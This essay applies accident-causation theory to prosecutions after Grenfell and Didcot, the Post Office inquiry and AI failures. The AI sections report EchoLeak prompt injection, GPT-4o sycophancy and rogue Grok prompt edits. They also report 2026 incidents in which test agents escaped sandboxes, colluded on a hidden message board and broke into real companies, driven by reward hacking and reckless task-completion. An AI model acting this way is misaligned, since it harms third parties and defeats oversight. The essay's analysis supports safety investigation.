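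On 30 September 2026 the Metropolitan Police sent prosecutors full files on 54 people and 20 companies and organisations over the Grenfell Tower fire, as Reuters' *UK police ask prosecutors to consider manslaughter charges over Grenfell fire* reported. The possible offences include corporate manslaughter, gross negligence manslaughter, fraud and misconduct in public office. Nobody had been charged when the files were sent. In LBC's *More than 50 people and 20 firms could face charges, including manslaughter*, the Crown Prosecution Service said it remained confident of deciding on charges before the fire's tenth anniversary in June 2027. By the time they sent the files, the police had examined the roles of more than 15,000 people and 700 organisations. Their investigation had cost about £150 million by May 2026, according to LBC's *Police seek to charge up to 57 individuals and 20 organisations*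 (2026).

The 2007 Act lets a jury combine the failings of senior managers within one organisation, but not the failings of separate organisations. If a manufacturer, an architect, a contractor and a landlord each left one weakness, the prosecution must show, for each one it charges, that its own breach was gross and helped to cause the deaths. A prosecution could therefore fail because fault was spread across companies, much as one failed in 1990 because fault was spread across managers. The Act's exclusion for public policy decisions would probably cover ministers' decisions about building regulations, although the inquiry counted government among the causes.

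Delay is a problem in smaller cases too. On 1 December 2026, the Crown Prosecution Service announced corporate manslaughter charges against two companies over the February 2016 collapse at Didcot Power Station, which killed four demolition workers (*Two companies and five people charged in connection with Didcot Power Station*). The first hearing is due on 25 February 2027, according to The Construction Index's *After a decade, Didcot charges brought*.

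Hong Kong has moved faster after a comparable fire. In November 2025, a blaze at the Wang Fuk Court housing complex killed 168 people. A cigarette probably started it, and scaffolding nets that were not fire-retardant helped to spread it. Inquisitr's *Hong Kong authorities charge two firms and seven people with manslaughter* (2026) reports that the authorities brought charges, including manslaughter, in June 2026, four months before a judge-led committee published its findings. No trial had taken place a year after the fire, so it is not yet clear whether charging quickly has weakened the prosecution's case.

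### How a government department used Reason

Public inquiries in Britain cannot determine criminal or civil liability, but organisations still use them to argue about responsibility. At the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, one organisation relied on Reason's 1990 article. Horizon, the accounting system in post offices, had faults that made money appear to be missing. The Post Office pursued the people who ran the branches, and many were bankrupted or wrongly convicted.

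The Department for Business and Trade, through which the government owns the Post Office, filed its closing statement in December 2024. The department apologised and admitted that the government had failed to prevent the harm. It listed four layers of oversight: the Post Office's managers, its board, the government's corporate governance specialists, and ministers. It argued that no system of risk management is infallible, and that extra layers cost money and can make the facts harder to reach. In its account, Horizon "was the place where the holes in the 'Swiss Cheese' aligned", while ministers had to spread their attention over a colossal range of other risks. It concluded that it would be wrong to blame ministers because not all of them had concentrated on occasional complaints. A footnote cites Reason's article.

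The article does not include the Swiss cheese image, which Reason adopted later. More importantly, Reason traced latent failures mainly to senior decision makers, so a reader who applied the article to the Post Office would start with decisions made at the top, such as the policy of keeping the company at arm's length from ministers. The department defended that policy as the only sensible option, and it may be right. Reason later accepted that even a sound decision can create a latent condition, but someone then has to look for it.

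The department's evidence also suggests that the holes did not line up by chance. Ministers relied on officials, who relied on the Post Office to tell the truth. Stephen Lovegrove, a former head of the government's shareholder body, said that it did not seek assurances before relying on what public companies told it, because asking would have implied that it expected dishonest answers. Every layer above the managers therefore depended on the same source. When that source gave false information, the layers tended to fail together, like the invented plant's four defences during a staff shortage. Another layer reading the same reports would have helped little, as the department said, but one with its own information might have helped a great deal.

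The department conceded some upstream faults. Officials had often advised ministers as if the rule against interfering in operations were "inflexible dogma", and this advice is a good example of a latent condition. But the department agreed with witnesses who thought the structures "not fundamentally deficient", and it ended by asking whether the scandal was ultimately about the people and the system that put them in place. Much of the blame belongs to people in the Post Office who misled others. But the theory is about decisions at the top, and the department used it mainly to explain why those at the top could not have been expected to notice.

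### Deterrence and silence

Prosecuting organisations is meant partly to make other organisations fix their latent conditions before anyone dies. The best evidence that enforcement can do this comes from measures lighter than prosecution, such as California's random inspections. Matthew Johnson, one of the economists who studied those inspections, later examined press releases in which the American workplace safety regulator named employers it had penalised heavily. He estimated that one press release improved compliance at other workplaces as much as 210 inspections would have. This is encouraging for the publicity orders in the 2007 Act, since a large company may fear bad publicity more than a fine.

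The evidence is weaker for corporate manslaughter prosecutions, which are rare and slow. A demolition manager who heard about the Didcot collapse in 2016 would have waited more than ten years to hear of a charge. Deaths at work in Britain had also been falling for decades before the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act came into force in 2008, so a further fall after that is little evidence of its effect.

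The evidence that prosecution silences people is also thin, and most of it concerns cases against individuals, such as the fall in reports after Dutch prosecutors took air traffic controllers to court. In an example involving witnesses, people from firms that worked on the Grenfell refurbishment asked in early 2020 for protection before they would give evidence to the public inquiry, because they had a right not to incriminate themselves. The Attorney General promised that prosecutors would not use a person's oral evidence against that person. The inquiry could then question them, and the police could still use the companies' documents.

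Prosecuting a company threatens a nurse or a mechanic less directly than prosecuting them personally, but individuals often face charges beside the company, as five people do over Didcot. Staff reports can also become evidence of what managers knew. The captains' requests for indicator lights are the most damaging documents in the Herald case, and a cautious lawyer might advise a ferry company not to take such requests in writing. The 2007 Act partly discourages this, because a jury could treat a habit of keeping hazards out of writing as an attitude that encouraged the breach.

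Companies also have to decide whether to report themselves. For fraud and bribery, a prosecutor can offer a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid conviction by paying a penalty and making reforms. Parliament did not extend these agreements to most of the offences covered by the 2026 Act, and Slaughter and May think this may influence whether companies come forward. The firm lists effective whistleblowing procedures, prompt investigation and cooperation among the reasons a prosecutor might decide against charging a company. These practices bring latent conditions to light, but they are not a defence, and the prosecutor decides whether to take them into account.

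## Sorting the causes of an AI failure

Courts and disciplinary boards judge people and organisations, and in nearly all the accidents above a person made the last error before the harm. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by using tools such as a web browser or an email account. When an agent does harm, however, the program itself may have taken the last action, so an investigator has to decide who or what was at the front line.

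### Three candidates for the front line

In 2024 the AI researcher Buck Shlegeris asked an agent to find a computer on his network and log in to it, then walked away and forgot that it was running. The agent then modified the system and left the machine unusable, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025). The user, the deployer who set the agent up, or the agent itself could have committed the active failure. Shlegeris seems to have been both user and deployer.

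An ordinary user request is usually a local trigger. It takes effect within seconds, as an active failure does, but it is not an error, since answering requests is what the system is for. Users do commit active failures when they approve a payment without reading it or ask for help with a crime. Shlegeris's absence is closer to a latent condition, because it removed a safeguard and mattered only because the agent then went wrong. In other cases the user does nothing. EchoLeak, a flaw researchers found in Microsoft's Copilot assistant in 2025, let an outsider extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions, even if the recipient clicked on nothing.

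The staff who deploy an AI system choose its model, write its standing instructions and decide what it may access. Their errors mostly create latent conditions, because they usually make these decisions long before any harm, and the harm needs a further event. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who build software on ready-made models and surveyed 86. Most knew the risks well, but their precautions were often inadequate in the early stages of preparing a project and selecting a model. An exception is a change to the instructions of a live product, which can be an active failure because it takes effect at once, like the head-office engineer's wrong setting that opened a valve.

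The agent meets the timing test most clearly. But Reason defines errors and violations in terms of plans and intentions, and it is debatable whether a program has either in his sense. Ezell and colleagues avoid the question by defining an agent's "cognitive errors" as observable flaws in what it does, without assuming a human-like mind. An investigator can use "active failure" in the same way, to record that the agent's action did immediate harm.

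Agents can create latent conditions too. In one of the researchers' examples, a coding assistant adds payments to a website but leaves out the code for handling errors. The site might work normally until the first payment fails.

### From public reports to a framework for agents

Early attempts to classify the causes of AI failures relied on public information. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, worked from press reports because AI companies, unlike airlines, had no duty to report accidents. For each incident, annotators recorded the system's goal, the technology it probably used and the likely technical causes, and marked each entry "known" or "potential". After 41 incidents, slightly more than half the entries were "potential". The taxonomy had no place for organisational causes, though its designers planned to add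 other perspectives.

Ezell and colleagues published their framework in August 2025. It draws on human-factors methods such as HFACS and treats an incident as the end of a chain of causes, which fall into three types:

- *System factors* are features of the agent that stay the same whoever uses it. They include the data and human feedback used in training, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, which the model receives with every request) and the scaffolding, meaning the ordinary code that connects the model to users and tools.
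- *Contextual factors* belong to the particular use. The task may be vague or conflict with other instructions, a tool may be broken or too powerful, and information may be missing, false or malicious.
- *Cognitive errors* are failures to notice something, to understand it, to choose a sensible course of action or to carry it out.

In the EchoLeak case, the scaffolding that failed to filter the email was a system factor and the malicious email was a contextual one. The public advisories don't contain enough detail to identify the cognitive error. Copilot may have treated the hidden commands as the user's own, or it may have recognized that they weren't and complied anyway. Clearer marking of untrusted text would help with the first error but might do nothing about the second.

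The framework sorts causes by where they are, while Reason sorted them by when they arose, so their categories don't always match. In EchoLeak, system factors correspond to latent conditions, contextual factors to local triggers and cognitive errors to active failures. But giving an agent more access than its task needs is a contextual factor in the framework, even though it may have been in place for months, as latent conditions often are. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that some factors fit two categories, and advise analysts to pick whichever best suggests a remedy.

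The framework's list of causes is also limited to the product. Unlike HFACS, it has no categories for management, so an investigator can fill in every heading without recording the developer's deadlines, testing or decision to release the model.

### The records an investigator needs

Ezell and colleagues matched each type of factor to the records that could confirm or rule it out.

| Record | Factors it helps to test |
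|---|---|
| System prompt, and logs of the scaffolding | System |
| User's requests, and any web pages or emails the agent read | Contextual |
| Model's written reasoning, answers and actions | All three |
| Change logs, training documents and code | System |
| Tool permissions, errors and state | Contextual |
| Exact model version and settings, and access to the model | All three, mainly by rerunning the incident |

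Developers hold most of these records. The researchers recommend that incident reports include the less sensitive ones, such as the model version and the tools involved, and that companies keep the rest in case an investigator asks for them.

Logs don't last long. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, deleted customers' inputs and outputs after 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to store nothing for some approved customers. These limits protect privacy, but a latent condition can lie dormant for years. If someone discovers in December that an agent has been misreading invoices since March, the earliest conversations may be gone. Change logs matter more then, because they record decisions to change the system and contain no customer data.

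### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

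OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave a fuller account. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and included changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

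A calculation with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 4 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance 1.5 points towards flattery. With any one change, the candid answer still leads by 2.5 points, and with any two, by 1 point. With all three, the flattering answer leads by half a point, so training begins to favour it. Each change is necessary and none is sufficient, which is how Reason described the causes of accidents.

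The combined model did well on OpenAI's standard tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call".

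| Finding | Type in the framework | In Reason's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Users' ratings became a reward signal | System (feedback) | Latent condition |
| Combined changes weakened the main signal | System (feedback or learning methods) | Latent condition |
| A user described a grudge or a rash plan | Contextual, if anything | Local trigger |
| The model endorsed it | Cognitive error (decision-making) | Active failure |
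| No launch test measured sycophancy | None | Latent condition |
| OpenAI launched despite testers' doubts | None | Depends on where the accident begins |

The two findings without a type are the ones a manager could most easily have changed. OpenAI aimed its remedies largely at them. It promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement.

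Like the missing O-rings on Flight 855, the launch is hard to classify because the answer depends on when the accident began. If it began with a particular conversation, the launch was an earlier event that left a weakness in place. If it began on 24 April, the launch was its first event, and the harm then required only ordinary use of the chatbot. The second description seems better, because a flaw that appears in ordinary use within three days was hardly dormant. The reward signals and the missing test fit the definition of a latent condition more easily, because they were in place earlier and did no harm to the public until the launch.

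This account comes from OpenAI's investigation of itself, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment in which the changes "may have played a part". It did not report retraining the model without one of the changes, which would have tested the explanation directly. Hindsight may also have made the testers' unease look more significant than it was. Judging whether vague doubts are a good warning would require counting how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well.

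### An edited instruction at xAI

Three weeks later, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began telling users of the social network X about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, even in replies about unrelated subjects such as baseball, video games and a dog show (Newsday, 2025). The computer scientist Jen Golbeck inferred that somebody had written the response into Grok's instructions, because chatbots normally vary their answers and these made nearly identical points.

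She was essentially right. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt on X at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and had bypassed the company's review process.

A single edit caused the behaviour, so an investigator needs only the change log and the old and new prompts to explain it. In Reason's terms, the edit was an active failure, and a violation if the employee knew the rule. It took effect at once and did not have to coincide with other failures. Ezell and colleagues nevertheless cite it as a problem with a system prompt, which makes it a system factor, like GPT-4o's training. The framework therefore puts a tendency that emerged from several training decisions in the same category as an instruction that was a few hours old.

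The Grok case also had a latent condition, since an employee could change the prompt without review. This had already caused trouble in February 2025, when users noticed an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" and said the system was working as it should, because outsiders had seen the prompt and the company had reversed the change. This was repair in Westrum's sense, since xAI treated the fault as one person's. After the May incident, xAI promised checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review.

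In a third incident, an update to code that Grok relied on brought back deprecated instructions late on 7 July 2025, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) describes. They stayed live for 16 hours. The instructions had presumably sat harmlessly in the code until then, as a latent condition does until something triggers it. Grok's makers found the lines responsible through ablations, experiments that remove one part at a time to see what changes. According to their statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), these lines included one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct" and another telling it to reply "just like a human".

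An engineer can delete a sentence from a prompt and rerun the model the same afternoon. A trained tendency is harder to remove because it is spread across billions of numbers inside the model, and the engineer may have to repeat part of the training to remove one of its causes.

### How an AI agent differs from a worker

Reason's theory describes organisations staffed by people, who vary. One ferry officer may be tired while another is alert, and an error by one does not affect the rest. A tendency trained into an AI model is present in every copy at once, so when GPT-4o became sycophantic, there were no unaffected copies to take over.

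This also weakens any defence that uses a second copy to check the first. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites recent experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, as the invented plant's four defences did during a staff shortage. But a single repair also reaches every copy. OpenAI replaced a faulty model everywhere in about a day, and no airline could change its mechanics' habits that quickly.

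The substitution test, which asks whether a comparable colleague would have done the same, also loses its meaning if the substitute is another copy of the agent, because the copy will probably do the same. A different company's model would be more informative. If it behaves safely with the same task and tools, the cause probably lies in the first model, and if it fails too, the task or the tools are more suspect.

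A second difference is that the agent is a product of the decisions under study. Managers influence a nurse's fatigue and training, but they didn't create her character, her earlier education or her tendency to make slips. An agent's skills and weaknesses come from its developer's choices of data, rewards and instructions, and from what its deployers and users add. "The model made a mistake" is therefore a poor place for an investigation to stop, because there is no independent worker to retrain or replace. These decisions can still cause mistakes that nobody chose. For example, nobody at OpenAI decided that ChatGPT should encourage rash plans.

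An AI agent cannot take responsibility. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying its work as carefully as a junior operator's and restricting its authority like that of an untrusted computer account. Independent checks that the agent cannot switch off should enforce these limits.

The agent's explanations of its own conduct are also uncertain evidence. VentureBeat reported that after the May incident, Grok told a user that "some rogue employee at xAI" had tweaked its prompts. This may have been true, but a model can at most read its current instructions and has no record of who changed them. Grok most likely assembled its reply from public posts, so the reply adds nothing to xAI's statement.

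The reasoning that many models write out before they act is more useful. Ezell and colleagues mention a test in which an OpenAI agent's written reasoning contained a plan to cheat by skipping the checks on its code. But they warn that such reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. They also warn that if developers penalise a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to hide them while still behaving badly. Human witnesses misremember too, as Fischhoff and Beyth found. A reasoning trace dates from the moment of the action, so hindsight can't alter it, but it may never have been accurate.

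Investigators can make up for some of this by experiment. If they have the same model version, instructions and inputs, they can rerun an AI incident a thousand times with the malicious email or the surplus permission removed, and count how often the harm still occurs. Nobody could do the same for the invented hospital's fatal night by adding a second nurse.

### From behaviour back to training data

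A rerun can show that a model has a bad tendency but not where the tendency came from. Sometimes a simple comparison can help find the source. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* recounts how, starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the chatbot's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of the responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, making them nearly 80 times as common per response there as elsewhere. OpenAI found that a reward signal used to train that personality had favoured creature metaphors, and that further training had spread the habit.

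This fits the idea of a latent condition better than GPT-4o's sycophancy does, because it went unnoticed for a while and passed from one model to the next. Gizmodo reported that GPT-5.5 was already in training when staff found the cause, and it acquired the habit too. Goblins are harmless, but a dangerous habit could spread the same way and might be rarer or harder to count.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) describes a more systematic method, applied to OLMo 2, an openly published model trained partly on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. The method compares the change in the model's internal activity that accompanies a behaviour with the change associated with each training pair, then ranks the pairs by similarity. Xiao and Aranguri used it to discover that the model would comply with dangerous requests if the user added harmless formatting instructions.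 This weakness arose unintentionally from contaminated training pairs and stayed hidden until a request included such instructions.

They then checked the result by retraining. Removing the highest-ranked pairs reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%, and swapping their "better" and "worse" labels instead reduced it by 78%. This is much stronger evidence than a plausible story about the data. However, over a third of the behaviour remained after filtering, so the removed pairs were not the whole cause.

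The effects of reinforcement learning are harder to trace, because the model learns from answers it wrote itself during training. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) describes planting a behaviour in a small model, because "an attribution method can only be tested where a findable cause exists". The experimenters rewarded the model for responding to one nonsense word with another, so they knew the cause in advance. In earlier runs, they had removed the rewarded answers and retrained, and the score for the behaviour fell by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 in three repetitions. Removing the same number of other answers made no difference.

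Such a cause may not exist in a case like GPT-4o's. In the invented example with three changes, removing any one of them would fix the sycophancy, so each would seem wholly responsible. With four such changes, removing any one would leave the flattering answer ahead, and a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that none mattered. Retraining with every combination takes 16 runs for four changes and 1,024 for ten, which no company would pay for on a large model.

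Developers could instead prepare during training to trace later failures. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DebugLM*, trained models to associate their responses with tags that identify the dataset responsible. They report accurate tracing, even when training has several stages. But the model learns to produce these tags and could get them wrong, so an investigator would want to confirm them by retraining. The method also does not help with models trained without it.

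All these methods trace a failure no further than a dataset or a reward. OpenAI could use them to find which signal taught GPT-4o to flatter users, but not why the company launched the model without testing it for flattery. To learn why, an investigator would need launch criteria, internal messages and interviews, as the ATSB did at Qantas.

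## What the AI agent incidents of 2026 were traced to

In the summer of 2026, two AI companies published investigations of break-ins by their own agents. OpenAI's agents had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and Anthropic's Claude models had entered those of several other organisations. Nobody had told the agents to do this. They were taking tests of hacking skill, and both companies had deliberately switched off the safeguards used in their public products to measure everything the models could do, much as Chernobyl's operators switched off safety systems for a test. Without those safeguards, the companies relied mostly on the sandbox, the closed computing environment in which each test ran, to keep the tests safe.

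### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In OpenAI's ExploitGym test, an agent must attack a piece of software through one specified weakness. OpenAI explained in a technical report of 26 August 2026 that agents in this test had reached the public internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, they took control of parts of Hugging Face's live systems and copied private code and data. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and had never intended to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

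Two staff members of METR, an independent research organisation that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, although they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was out of bounds.

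The two accounts differ on what the agents wanted. OpenAI described them as cheating by looking for solutions online. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found an improper way to produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to check their method. As METR understood it, OpenAI had never set up that check, so answers obtained that way would have passed. If METR is right, hundreds of agents attacked a company to evade a check that did not exist, and hiding the answers better would not have stopped them.

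### Warnings before the attack

The agents had been behaving this way for more than two months by then. OpenAI's narrative begins on 8 May, when an agent in a training run could not reach the files its task required and tried to get out through a shared service that supplied software packages. OpenAI's table of events, however, lists agents first writing to that service on 20 April. On 12 May another agent left a note there asking for a missing file. Others found the notes and added their own, and by 26 May some agents had reached the internet.

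OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble on three occasions:

- Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and to the message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had put the shared service out of action, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service and closed the gaps they had found. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

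OpenAI's responders identified the message board on 27 June, more than a week before the company resumed testing. But OpenAI wrote that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or understand its significance. The FAA's managers similarly failed to act on a danger that controllers in the Washington tower had recognised. OpenAI's response in July was what Westrum called repair, because it fixed one piece of software without changing the agents' habit.

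OpenAI conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a faster response. The alert of 27 June is hard to judge fairly, because hacking tests produce suspicious traffic by design and OpenAI did not say how many similar alerts had proved harmless. Hindsight matters much less for 5 July, because agents had taken over a service meant to help contain them and any responder could see that this was serious.

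OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But an alert had already reached the on-call staff in June, and on 27 June the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. The more promising change is a rule that responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

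### What OpenAI found in its tests and training

OpenAI called the incident an outlier and attributed it to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": the test contained impossible tasks, the models kept working on them for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew the models away from their goal.

According to OpenAI's figures, none of the three conditions was rare. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, and METR reports that the test's designers think 30–40% of the target programs can't be attacked in the intended way. OpenAI had trained the main model for persistence, and agents had been leaving each other notes since May.

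The three were not independent either. An agent with an impossible task keeps working, and OpenAI found that the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join the message board. The 22% of tasks that went unsolved made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed there, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Impossible tasks produced several of the failures that had to coincide, as the staff shortage did at the invented plant.

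The main model's training had also taught it some of this behaviour. AI developers call it reward hacking when a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing it. It found an improper way to reach the original and copied it, and the training process rewarded the copy. OpenAI searched the records of the model's training runs and found that such cheating became more common as training went on, as did attempts to probe parts of the system outside the task. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as frequent, but serious ones, such as those that shared data, became much more common.

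Some of that training took place while the message board and the route to the internet were open, so a leak that staff could have closed in May became part of the model's training. That training produced the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July.

These counts show that the behaviour grew while training rewarded it, but not how the model would have behaved without the rewards. Testing that would take a comparison like the one by Xiao and Aranguri, who removed suspect training data and retrained. In a similar experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a version of its Opus 4.8 model on 80 flawed tasks that models could cheat on, then ran it through a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic reported that this version attacked the simulated company in 38% of runs, while eight of its ordinary models never did. The experiment supports OpenAI's explanation better than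 OpenAI's own evidence does, although the simulated break-in was much easier than the real one and no normal training run contains such a concentration of bad tasks.

On the security side, OpenAI had given all the agents the same credentials for the shared service so they could install software. It had also focused its monitoring of models' written reasoning on internal coding work and watched research much less closely. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards should be independent of one another, a point Reason did not make in his account of defences.

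### Claude on the open internet

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July led Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts of its own hacking tests, and on 30 July it disclosed three incidents. In August, Anthropic staff collecting transcripts for METR came across a batch that the search had missed. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, that had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

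The same outside partner had built all the tests. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the prompts stated which computers were off limits. Each incident involved a different model:

- Claude Opus 4.7 could not break into the fictional company it was supposed to attack. It found a real company with nearly the same name and attacked that in four separate runs. In the most aggressive one, it downloaded user records and deleted an account.
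- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An unreleased research model broke into a system that had nothing to do with the test, and stopped when it recognised that its target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task. The command for doing so did not work, because of a fault in Anthropic's setup. The model tried to give up seven more times, and in between it broke into a machine belonging to someone else.

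The broken exit command in the January incident is a clear example of a latent condition. It did no harm until an agent needed to quit, and staff could have found the fault by trying the command once.

Anthropic has changed its explanation of the other three. In July it considered them closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly described the real internet as part of a simulation. By early September it had decided that what a model wrote did not justify such strong claims about what it believed. It now attributes the incidents to the open connection and two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

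The new explanation rests on experiments that investigators of a ferry or airliner accident could not run. Anthropic's researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the original model's actions one at a time, without the surrounding context. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the original model clearly recognised evidence of real systems in about 1% of its steps.

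The researchers also restarted the models partway through and changed what they saw. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of reruns. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut this to about 23%, and an instruction from the operator cut it to zero. The lack of a statement of what was out of bounds probably mattered a good deal in that incident.

Mythos 5 was harder to stop. A reminder to stay within the task stopped it 90% of the time when given right before the next action, but only 40% of the time when given three steps earlier. Anthropic now requires every test prompt to state what is out of bounds, which is sensible. But if a reminder loses much of its effect within three steps, an instruction at the start may not be enough for a test that runs for well over a thousand steps.

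### A training choice and an audit that gave no warning

Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Milder forms appeared during training but did not become more common as it went on, so the rewards did not obviously encourage them.

Anthropic did find one decision it now regrets. Before release, it trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first included a few exercises meant to teach a model where to stop, such as impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. The second left them out, partly because weak evidence suggested they made the model lazy. The second version did slightly worse on tests of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend), but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.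 The company is now "reasonably confident" that leaving out the exercises was a mistake, made on imperfect information.

The evidence for this is suggestive. In a later experiment, a version of Mythos 5 trained on a wider range of such exercises scored 2.8 on average for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), against 4.1 for the released model. But that experiment tested a larger set of exercises than the one Anthropic had dropped. The released version also differed from its rival in that its training penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. A model that has learned not to ask questions might also be less likely to check whether a target is permitted, though this is speculation. In any case, the choice concerned only Mythos 5, so it can't explain what the Opus models did.

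Anthropic audits each model's alignment before release, but its audit of Mythos 5 gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The auditors had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained some signs that it was simulated and others that it was real. Anthropic has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. These rates probably overstate how often the models would do this in ordinary use, because the automated auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour. But they suggest that such a test would have given a warning, much as a test for sycophancy might have stopped the GPT-4o update.

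Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes underlying problems. By the spring, the company was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. It stopped changes to them for about a month in April and found faults in more than 10%. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, and flawed tasks stayed in use. A company-wide effort to improve security that spring overlooked tests run by outside partners. Staff generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, and only after the tests, which helps explain why the record of a January intrusion went unread until August.

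### Sorting the findings

The table lists missed signals separately, because they are chances to notice a latent condition and not conditions themselves.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Active failures | Agents broke into Hugging Face and copied private data | Models broke into other organisations' systems, and one published a harmful package |
| Latent conditions in the tests | Tasks that nobody could solve; safeguards off | No stated limits; a broken exit command; safeguards off |
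| Latent conditions in containment | One shared service, with the same credentials for every agent | An internet connection left open by mistake, with little behind it |
| Latent conditions in training | Rewards for cheating and for probing the system | Flawed tasks; for Mythos 5, no exercises in when to stop |
| Latent conditions in oversight | Little monitoring of research work | Only samples of transcripts reviewed; no audit of this situation |
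| Missed signals | Forbidden internet access in May; the alert of 27 June; the takeover found on 5 July | Warnings about training tasks dismissed; milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier models |

OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July does not fit well in any of these rows. It came before the attack, but agents were out again within about a day, so it was hardly dormant, like the launch of the sycophantic GPT-4o.

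The companies' missed signals call for different remedies. OpenAI had alarms but did not act on them in time, so it needed clearer authority to stop a test. Anthropic had no alarm for these incidents, so it needed a person or program to read the transcripts. Outsiders were quicker in both cases. Hugging Face announced its break-in three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents, and the software library removed Mythos 5's package within an hour.

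### Who investigated, and where they stopped

Each company investigated itself. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security firm, to check its key findings, and invited METR and Redwood to review the agents' behaviour. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm it.

The review covered only 26 June to 13 July, a period OpenAI chose, which leaves out the notes in May and the first warning. The agreement also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked, and how well OpenAI had investigated and responded. The review considered whether the test itself had contributed because OpenAI asked for that question to be included. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published review, although METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions had been removed except where the text notes it. METR took no payment but accepted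 computing credits worth about $400,000.

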